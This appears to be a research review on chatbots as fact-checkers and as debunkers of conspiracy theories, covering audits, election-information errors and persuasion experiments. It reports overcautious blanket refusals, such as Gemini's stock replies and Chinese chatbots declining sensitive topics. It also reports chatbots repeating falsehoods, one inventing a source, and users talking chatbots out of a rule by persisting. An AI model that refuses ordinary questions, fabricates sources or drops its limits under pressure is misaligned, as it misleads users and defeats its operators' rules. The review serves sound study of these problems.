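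These figures sound worse than they are, because a chatbot can't agree with every expert when the experts disagree with each other. *Fact-check?* reports a larger comparison of 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. By that measure, Grok-3 was nearly as consistent with a professional as another professional would be, but its answer still doesn't settle a disputed post.

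A chatbot could also avoid some errors by declining to answer. Li and Bakker instructed their note-writing system to return nothing when it couldn't find enough evidence. Declining is easier for a system that chooses which posts to write notes on than for one that a user has asked a direct question.

### What a wrong fact-check does

Early evidence on AI fact-checks was discouraging. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines with a language model's verdict on each. Wrong or uncertain verdicts made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when the model had labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

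Newer results are better. In *@Grok Is This True?*, an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Newer models that can search the web probably give fewer wrong or unsure verdicts, which would explain the improvement. But this result doesn't suggest that people have become better at ignoring wrong verdicts. Each error may do as much harm as it did in 2024, even if errors are now rare enough for the average effect to be good.

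In the experiment, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. This fits the finding that warnings about a model's political bias make it less persuasive. An accurate chatbot can fail to persuade some people because of what they think of the company behind it.

### How ordinary chatbots respond to false claims

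Someone may also mention a misconception to a chatbot while asking about something else. Whether it gets corrected then depends on whether the chatbot objects. Several teams have tested this by asking popular chatbots about claims the teams knew to be false. For *Just Asking Questions* (2026), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues posed as someone who was "casually curious" about nine conspiracy theories. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims in the news, as in its June 2025 audit (NewsGuard, 2025). It also worked with the American broadcaster NPR on the test reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026). *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) compares Western and Chinese chatbots.

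| Test | Date | Chatbots | False claims | Answers that rebutted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FitzGerald and colleagues | October to December 2024 | ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Copilot, Gemini Flash 1.5, Perplexity, Grok-2 Mini in two modes | Nine conspiracy theories | 73% (neutral questions), 78% (leading questions) |
| NewsGuard | June 2025 | 11 chatbots | That month's news | 60% |
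| NPR | July 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI | 15 stories spread by Russia, China and Iran | About 75% |
| Lin and Blachez | Published August 2026 | 10 Western chatbots | Pro-China claims | 76% |
| Lin and Blachez | Published August 2026 | 7 Chinese chatbots | Pro-China claims | 47% |

The percentages don't show a trend, because the questions and the scoring differed. NPR also named only the products, and companies often change the model behind a product. Still, all the tests of Western chatbots suggest that an ordinary chatbot usually rebuts a false claim without being told to, but fails too often for users to rely on it.

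The way chatbots fail has changed. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, NewsGuard found that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they gained access to live web searches. The remaining answers, presumably rebuttals, therefore rose from

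100 − 18 − 31 = 51%

to 65%. Chatbots corrected more false claims and repeated more of them, because they had stopped staying silent.

Refusing to answer isn't always safer than answering, because a user who gets no answer keeps the misconception. The Chinese chatbots scored low mainly because they refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. In late 2024, Gemini Flash 1.5 gave FitzGerald and colleagues a stock reply to 36 of roughly 90 questions, mostly on politics, and suggested trying Google Search instead.

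### Old mysteries and breaking news

Chatbots were good at rebutting familiar theories with a clear answer, such as the claim that the US government staged the 11 September attacks. They did much worse on the Kennedy assassination, where all seven tended to present the conspiracy theories alongside the official account without choosing between them. One answer from ChatGPT 4 Mini raised possible CIA involvement in its first sentence, before naming Lee Harvey Oswald. The Kennedy assassination was also the most common subject in the 2024 experiments where a chatbot tried to correct participants' beliefs, so an ordinary chatbot would have challenged many of those participants far less.

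Chatbots also have trouble with recent events. When FitzGerald and colleagues asked about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, the chatbots offered fewer factual rebuttals than on older political conspiracy theories. In the June 2025 audit, the false claim chatbots repeated most often was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during its war with Israel. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how AI-generated footage and recycled videos spread widely during the war. Chatbots can get a new event wrong even when given the facts in advance, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did after Charlie Kirk's murder. Indicator advises against relying on a single Grok answer about fast-moving news.

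Live web search helps only if the chatbot finds good sources. In its test, NPR asked how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition for their president's resignation. ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about a similar petition, Copilot cited a site from a network of fake news outlets and repeated its false figure. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher quoted by NPR, has found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is usually the case in the first days after an event.

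Some answers are partly right and partly wrong. NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a rebuttal. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have come away believing a false story and thinking that a respectable magazine had reported it.

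Chatbots still let false stories go unchallenged less often than search engines did. NPR counted a search engine as failing if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries rebutted most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to rebut most of them. People see these summaries without deciding to consult a chatbot, so the summaries affect who gets corrected. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

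FitzGerald and colleagues found no sign that chatbots gave in to users who already seemed convinced. Leading questions, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", drew slightly more rebuttals than neutral ones. But the researchers used scripted questions and didn't argue back, so their audit can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot would have given in later in the conversation.

A small test before the November 2026 midterm elections suggests that users can overcome a chatbot's refusal by persisting. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all of them declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including the excuse that the user was "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini listed suitable candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter. Recommending a candidate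 differs from endorsing a false belief, but a chatbot that drops one rule under mild pressure may drop others.

### Errors on plain facts

Chatbots can also create misconceptions about simple facts. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of seven AI products, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained wrong or outdated facts, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The errors depended more on the product than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers contained such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gardner doesn't give model versions.

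Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through a developer interface. The researchers said they had compared this interface with the public website and found similar answers. Questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Error rates vary widely between studies. The same project found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its election questions, including those on candidates and policies. A May 2026 study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). For Grok, the figure was nearly 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy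 and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The two studies covered different products, asked different questions and probably had different standards for what counts as an error, and a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret without those details.

These rates also can't be compared directly with GPT-4 Turbo's near-perfect record in the 2024 experiments. That model mostly argued against old theories that had many published rebuttals. A registration deadline, by contrast, can change from one election to the next, and an outdated page may look as official as the current one.

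### Should a chatbot try to change beliefs?

Ordinary chatbots could correct people more effectively if developers told them to argue against misconceptions whenever one came up. Some people object that a chatbot shouldn't try to change anyone's beliefs. They argue that a person who asks a question wants information, and that it's wrong to secretly try to persuade them. Whoever writes the chatbot's instructions also decides what counts as a misconception, and the bunking experiments showed that the same model can argue persuasively for a false theory.

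Dollman ran into a version of this problem on debunkbot.com. He told the chatbot that ketogenic diets might have health benefits beyond reducing calories, and rated this as 55% likely. The claim was plausible, but the chatbot argued as though he were certain of something absurd. Its instructions were to persuade him out of the belief, and they didn't account for how reasonable it was.

FitzGerald and colleagues cite the philosopher Dentith, who argues that debunking can also show a lack of empathy for what may be a community's genuine concerns and alienate it further. Most chatbots that correct false beliefs are polite, which partly answers this objection, but Dollman found their friendliness generic and thought the people researchers most want to reach might find it patronizing.

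One reply is that a chatbot influences people even when it isn't meant to. If it lists the CIA, the Mafia and Oswald as possible killers of Kennedy, readers may conclude that the evidence for each is about equal. FitzGerald and colleagues therefore want chatbots to answer conspiratorial questions with firm rebuttals, whatever the topic. They also worry that believing a seemingly harmless theory makes people more open to others. But they acknowledge that some questions about the assassination remain open, and a chatbot that rebutted every suspicion about it would have to hide them. Their argument is a good reason for chatbots to state clearly what the evidence supports, but a weaker reason for them to aim to change the user's mind.

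Defenders of dialogues that correct false beliefs can also point out that giving people evidence respects their judgement in a way that flattery or pressure doesn't, since they remain free to reject it. This is only partly true, because people can rarely check a model's claims as they chat, and even true claims can mislead.

Secrecy is the easiest part of the objection to answer. Visitors to debunkbot.com knew that the chatbot would try to debunk their theory, and a similar warning in *Just the Facts* had no clear effect on how far belief fell. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose therefore probably does little to weaken its persuasive effect. But disclosure doesn't help people who never agreed to the conversation, such as customers of a company that adds a persuasive instruction to its help-desk chatbot.

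The operator could also have the chatbot inform people without trying to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, this made no clear difference to the results. Dollman suggests going further with a "CalibrationBot", which would try to match a person's confidence to the evidence. It would argue hard with someone who was 95% sure that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but mostly leave alone someone who thought a plausible claim about diet was 55% likely to be true. It might also have to raise people's confidence in a well-supported theory.

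This would remove the fixed conclusion that Dollman objected to, but the chatbot would need a good estimate of how likely each claim is. That seems feasible for well-studied theories. But on the disputed posts that people ask about on X, Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts about one time in seven, and in those cases at least one of them would have pushed people in the wrong direction.

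## Which topics and which audiences

Researchers have used chatbots to try to correct beliefs that people hold for very different reasons. People lose little by giving up the idea that we use only 10% of our brains, but a voter who stops believing that the 2020 election was stolen may end up at odds with friends and party. Antisemitic conspiracy theories are probably the hardest case so far, because they are centuries old and tied to prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had a model argue against them. The table shows their result alongside results on other topics.

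| Topic | Study | Model | Participants | Compared with | Effect of dialogue | Longest follow-up on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues, 2024, first experiment | GPT-4 Turbo | 774 | Unrelated chat | 16.8 points | 2 months |
| Any conspiracy theory | Same, second experiment | GPT-4 Turbo | 1,553 | Unrelated chat | 12.3 points | None |
| COVID-19 theories | Same, both experiments | GPT-4 Turbo | Part of the above | Unrelated chat | 11.8 points | None by topic |
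| Fraud in the 2020 election | Same, both experiments | GPT-4 Turbo | Part of the above | Unrelated chat | 10.6 points | None by topic |
| Antisemitic theories | Rabb and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,224 | Unrelated chat | 13.1 points | 5 weeks |
| Antisemitic theories | Same | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same | Message rejecting the belief | 9.3 points | 5 weeks |
| Shooting of Donald Trump | Costello and colleagues | Gemini | 472 | Unrelated chat | 7.0 points | None |
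| Killing of Charlie Kirk | Same | Gemini | 1,042 | Unrelated chat | 7.5 points | None |
| Psychology myths | Corbett and Tangen | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 375 | Unrelated chat | 36.6 points | 2 months |
| Psychology myths | Same | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same | Textbook-style passage | 9.8 points | 2 months |
| Intention to vaccinate against HPV | Sehgal and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,297 | No message | d = 0.48 | 45 days |

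Rows with different comparison groups can't be ranked directly. The same dialogue about psychology myths, with the same people, scores 36.6 points against an unrelated chat and 9.8 against a textbook-style passage. Rows that share a comparison group are hard to rank too, because the models, instructions and participants differed. All 2024 figures in the table and below predate the correction of that dataset.

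The 2024 experiments offer the fairest comparison between topics because everyone talked to the same kind of model under the same instructions. Costello and colleagues used software to group the theories by similarity, and 12 types were common enough to analyse. Belief fell significantly for all but one type, and it fell even for politically charged theories about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The differences between types could be due to chance.

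Topic could still matter. Only about 100 people named election fraud, so the 95% interval for that topic runs from 5.5 to 15.7 points, and the study could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points between topics. Participants also chose their own theories, and people who pick the Kennedy assassination may differ in many ways from people who pick a stolen election.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

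In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues asked 2,432 American adults, split roughly equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, to rate six antisemitic claims. The most popular claim was that powerful Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events. The least popular was that the historical evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated, though more than 10% of people still rated it above 50. About half of the sample, 1,224 people, rated at least one claim above 50 and went on to the experiment.

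Each participant explained their highest-rated claim in their own words, and the explanations had little in common. For instance, 112 people discussed the idea that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the makeup of the American population, and 60% of their supporting claims appeared in only one person's explanation. A leaflet answering the ten most common arguments would not have addressed most of what they believed.

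Some participants then discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was told to make the strongest case possible and to focus on facts instead of scolding. Others chatted about working from home. A third group also chatted about working from home, then read a message that gave no evidence but said an AI had evaluated their belief, found it to be a conspiracy theory and considered such theories dangerous.

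Belief fell 13.1 points more after the dialogue than after the unrelated chat (95% interval 10.5 to 15.7), which is about the same as for ordinary conspiracy theories in 2024. The advantage over the message was 9.3 points (6.4 to 12.1). The message by itself therefore lowered belief by about

13.1 − 9.3 = 3.8 points.

This eases the worry that participants lower their ratings out of politeness. People who read the message knew what the researchers thought of their belief, yet they moved less than a third as far as people who heard the evidence. Rabb and colleagues' conclusion that politeness can't explain their results goes slightly too far, because a single message puts less pressure on someone than a conversation with a program that keeps disagreeing. But the 3.8 points may also include some real persuasion, since a person can reasonably treat an AI's verdict as a small piece of evidence.

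The researchers also asked participants how favourably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100. If prejudice rests partly on false beliefs, correcting those beliefs should reduce it. Across all participants, ratings rose by 1.0 point relative to the unrelated chat, and the interval (−0.6 to 2.5) includes zero. But most participants had initially rated Jews at 50 or above, even though they believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Among the 266 who started below 50, the dialogue raised ratings by 7.3 points (3.5 to 11.2).

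Rabb and colleagues describe this as a 25% increase, which implies a starting average of about 29. On average, these participants therefore still ended up in the unfavourable part of the scale, but the change is notable because the conversation was about historical claims and the model hadn't been told to encourage empathy. Most earlier attempts to reduce prejudice relied on contact between groups or on asking people to imagine another person's point of view. Rand, Pennycook and Costello, in *Human-AI dialogue research*, list a related paper in which talking to a model made people's views of Muslims and Islam more favourable without making their views of Jews less favourable, so the effect may not be limited to one group.

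About five weeks later, 896 of the 1,224 participants answered the questions again. In the dialogue group, average belief had gone from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 straight after it, and was now 70.3. That group had kept

(82.3 − 70.3) ÷ (82.3 − 67.4) = 81%

of its fall. Rabb and colleagues nevertheless put the lasting effect at 49%, because belief in the comparison group also drifted down over the five weeks and narrowed the gap. Their estimate comes from asking how much of each person's immediate change was still there later, which is a rougher guide than comparing the randomly assigned groups. When they did compare the groups, the effect on belief was still significant. The effect on attitudes among people who had seen Jews unfavourably was not, so it is unclear whether that improvement lasted.

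### Election denial

The belief that one's own candidate lost through fraud is tied to party loyalty, and Stagnaro and colleagues note that such beliefs had resisted earlier attempts to correct them with information. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hopkins and colleagues tried conversation instead, in two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Each person described the fraud they believed in, and an AI fact-checked the description and argued against it. One version tailored its arguments to the information behind the person's claim, and another to the person's values.

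Both versions lowered people's confidence in their claim, compared with a control conversation and with a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. The two versions didn't differ significantly. The model checked the facts in both, so the result suggests that appealing to someone's values adds little to a factual rebuttal, or replaces little of it. It doesn't show how well the appeal would work alone, and the results for the no-facts version of *Just the Facts* give little reason to expect that it would work well.

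Party loyalty evidently doesn't make beliefs about the 2020 election immune to correction. In the 2024 experiments, belief in conspiracy theories about the election fell by 10.6 points, and Stagnaro and colleagues raised Republicans' confidence in the result by a similar amount with politically balanced written lessons. Conway's thesis found no change, but only 15 people had the relevant conversation. It is less certain that the change would survive the next few months of partisan news, because two thirds of the gain from the lessons disappeared within two weeks.

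### Climate change

*Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* (Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) covers both people who deny that humans are warming the planet and people who accept it but see no point in acting. A model can answer the deniers with measurements, but people in the second group may already accept those and object to the cost of acting, or think that one household makes no difference. Costello and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that language models can address climate scepticism. They also cite *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism* (Hornsey and colleagues, 2025), which found few false claims by the model.

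Getting climate sceptics to listen to a chatbot may be harder than persuading them once they do. In Wang's study, people who rejected the scientific consensus on climate change found ChatGPT's answers on the topic less credible than people who accepted it did.

### Theories that were true

A chatbot told to argue against whatever a person believes will sometimes argue against the truth. In the second 2024 experiment, the few people who named a real plot, such as MK Ultra or the international surveillance network ECHELON, didn't become significantly less sure of it.

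The significant difference that Costello and colleagues found between the true theories and the rest deserves little weight. The interval for the true theories alone spans 92 points, while the interval for the difference spans 25. A difference is normally at least as uncertain as either of the estimates being compared, so the two calculations must have treated uncertainty differently.

The other theories are more informative, because GPT-4 Turbo had rated every theory for plausibility on a five-point scale.

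| Plausibility of the theory | Share of participants | Change in belief relative to unrelated chat (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating (all true) | 1.2% | +6.5 (−39.4 to 52.5) |
| Second-highest rating (some true, some harmless) | 5.9% | −5.5 (−14.4 to 3.6) |
| Lowest rating | 30.3% | −16.3 (−21.2 to −11.4) |

Dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo lowered belief about three times as far in the theories the model rated least plausible as in those it rated fairly plausible. This is encouraging, since a model that could talk people out of anything would have done equally well with both. Participants may have noticed that the arguments against the plausible theories were weaker, or the model may have argued less firmly against theories it rated as plausible. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the same model rated the theories and argued against them.

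### Do checkable claims explain the pattern?

One explanation for these results is that dialogue works better when a belief rests on a specific, checkable claim than when a value or a decision is at stake. If someone thinks the moon landings were faked because no stars appear in the photographs, the model can explain why the stars are missing. But someone who thinks parents should decide about vaccines without pressure from the state hasn't made a factual mistake for the model to correct.

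The plausibility ratings fit this explanation, and so does research from before chatbots. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, Stasielowicz found larger effects when the arguments directly addressed the beliefs that the questionnaire measured. For example, rebutting myths about vaccines reduced conspiracy beliefs about vaccines but would probably do little to reduce those about the government. Decisions have been harder to change than beliefs. In the three-country HPV trial, talking to a chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate, but they didn't report more vaccinations than parents who received no message.

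Rabb and colleagues measured both belief and favourability towards Jews in the same people. The dialogue's effect was d = 0.64 on belief and d = 0.45 on favourability among those who had viewed Jews unfavourably. Favourability moved less than belief, as the explanation predicts, but the difference was not large. Perhaps some of the dislike depended on the claims the model had just rebutted.

Political opinions are a bigger problem for the explanation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders, AI shifted British people's views on policy proposals by about 13 points, as much as Claude lowered belief in antisemitic theories, even though most policy proposals involve values as well as facts. Boissin and colleagues' results don't fit well either. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other claims that experts reject fell by only 5, although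 a pseudoscientific claim is usually at least as easy to check as a secret plot.

Topics may differ more in how long the effect lasts than in its initial size. Only 1.9 points of the 13-point change in policy opinions remained after five to ten months, whereas the 2024 participants showed no decay after two months. A factual correction might last because the person remembers a reason for the new belief ("the fuel didn't have to melt the steel"), while an opinion on housing policy might change again when the person hears another argument. But the studies followed up at different intervals, and about half of the effect on antisemitic beliefs had gone after five weeks. The explanation is therefore plausible for differences among factual beliefs, but weak as an account of why facts and values should respond differently.

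A direct test would keep the topic the same and vary the question. Researchers could recruit opponents of a local wind farm and have the model argue with each of them about one of three questions, chosen at random: whether turbines ever produce more energy than it takes to build them, whether cheap electricity matters more than the view, or whether to sign a petition. If persuasion depends on how checkable the question is, the first conversation should have the largest effect, and the gap should be wider a few months later.

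### Who changes their mind

In their 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues found a U-shaped relationship between starting belief and the effect of the dialogue, so the effect did not steadily shrink as starting belief rose. In their smaller test on the survey marketplace Lucid, belief fell by 12.3 points among the 57 people who started at 90 or above, compared with 11.0 among all 101 participants. That test had no control group chatting about an unrelated topic, so regression to the mean probably explains part of the larger drop.

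The importance of the theory to the person mattered more. Participants rated how important it was to their personal beliefs or understanding of the world, and the effect shrank as importance rose. At the highest level, the dialogue lowered belief by 5.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 11.4), around half the effect in the second experiment. That estimate is imprecise, but two others are similar. Among the 37 people on Lucid who called their theory highly important, belief fell by 6.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant in so small a group. The comparable figure from *Just the Facts* was 8.0.

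How certain people are of a belief is easy to confuse with how important it is to them. Someone can be 100% sure that Oswald didn't act alone, think about it only once a year, and lose nothing by changing his mind. Someone who has built an understanding of politics around the same theory would have to rethink much else to give it up.

General conspiracy thinking is a third trait, which the researchers measured by averaging people's belief in 15 well-known theories. Its link with the effect wasn't statistically significant. One analysis estimated a fall of 9.1 points (2.7 to 15.4) for people in the top tenth, who endorsed nearly all of the theories. The causal forest, also used to study trust in AI, gave a median fall of 15.4 points for the top twentieth. These groups are largely the same people, so the gap between the two figures mostly reflects the difference in method.

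The results on age are similarly unclear. The causal forest ranked age as the most useful trait for predicting who would change in the first experiment and the third most useful in the second. A high rank means the method often split people by age when it looked for differences, but it doesn't show whether older people changed more or less than younger people. In an ordinary regression that included all the traits, age had no consistent effect.

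Politics had no consistent effect either. The 2024 study found no significant difference between parties, but this was a fairly weak test because only about a quarter of the participants were Republicans. Rabb and colleagues recruited the parties in equal numbers and also found no significant difference. In the early version of the bunking paper, political ideology made a difference in the first experiment but not in the next two. Partisans seem to react more strongly to a suggestion that the chatbot is biased than to the rebuttal of a theory.

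According to the causal forest, average belief fell in every group of participants with a similar mix of traits, by 6.6 to 20.5 points depending on the group, but many individuals in each group didn't change their minds.

### Strong deniers and conspiracy-minded people

Two findings about committed believers seem to conflict. Hopkins and colleagues found that the people who most strongly denied the 2020 election result changed their minds the most. Costello and colleagues found, in three experiments reported in the early version of the bunking paper, that correction worked less well, relative to bunking, on people who were generally more prone to believe in conspiracies.

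One of the two studies measured how strongly people held the belief under discussion, and the other measured how readily they see plots everywhere. A lifelong Republican who is certain the 2020 election was stolen, but thinks the moon landings were real and vaccines are safe, scores high on election denial and low on general conspiracy thinking. That person has one false belief, which conflicts with much of what they otherwise accept. Someone who is only half convinced about chemtrails but suspects a plot behind most other events has the opposite pattern, and may think an official denial is what a guilty government would say.

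The people in the two studies also started from different places. Hopkins and colleagues recruited people who endorsed fraud claims, while the bunking experiments admitted only people between 25 and 75, so they contained no strong believers in the theory under discussion. A strong believer has further to fall. Suppose a dialogue removes 16% of whatever belief a person has. Someone at 100 loses 16 points and someone at 60 loses

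0.16 × 60 = 9.6 points,

although both found the arguments equally convincing. Regression to the mean would widen that difference in any comparison of simple before-and-after drops, because the highest first ratings include the most flukes.

Because the analysis compared how far people moved in each direction, conspiracy-minded participants could have produced this result by being easier to persuade of a theory, without being harder to talk out of one. Still, Rabb and colleagues found a similar pattern without bunking. Their dialogue had a smaller effect on the quarter of participants with the highest average belief across all six antisemitic claims, and on people who saw Jews less favourably. A broad outlook seems to make correction somewhat less effective, while a strong belief in one particular theory doesn't seem to.

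If so, people who are very sure of one false claim may be among the best candidates for a chatbot that corrects false beliefs.

### Outside the United States and outside survey panels

Almost everything known about correcting conspiracy theories with chatbots comes from studies of Americans. The main exception is a study by Ballot and colleagues, which included both British and American adults. Other studies found that chatbots changed attitudes to vaccines in France, preferences between candidates in Canada and Poland, and vaccination rates among schoolgirls in China. These other studies make it unlikely that chatbots persuade only Americans, but none of them tested conspiracy theories.

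The results could differ in other countries. A model has less to draw on when the theory is local and the reliable sources are few or in a language it handles poorly. In the October 2026 test of American election information, questions in Spanish went unanswered more than twice as often as the same questions in English. The same rebuttal should also persuade fewer people where a government has recently covered up a disaster, because suspecting another cover-up is more reasonable there.

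American samples also leave people out. The 2024 participants were paid survey-takers who had passed a writing test. In one round of the second experiment, the researchers turned away 312 of 1,427 people for using a phone. On Lucid, whose respondents are closer to the general public but less attentive, only 211 of 901 people passed the attention checks, and about half of those had no conspiracy theory to discuss. The published effects were therefore measured in people who were willing and able to read several hundred words and type a reply, and many people who come across a correcting chatbot on their phones won't read that much or reply.

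The most important untested audience is people who are active in conspiracy groups. Costello and colleagues said in 2024 that they hadn't tested this audience, and no experiment seems to have recruited it since. The closest evidence comes from participants who called their theory extremely important. Their belief fell by about 6 points, which probably overestimates the effect on someone who runs a forum or travels to rallies. Such a person has usually heard the standard rebuttals and prepared answers. They also have friends who share the belief and will ask why they changed their mind, whereas most survey participants can change their minds without telling anyone.
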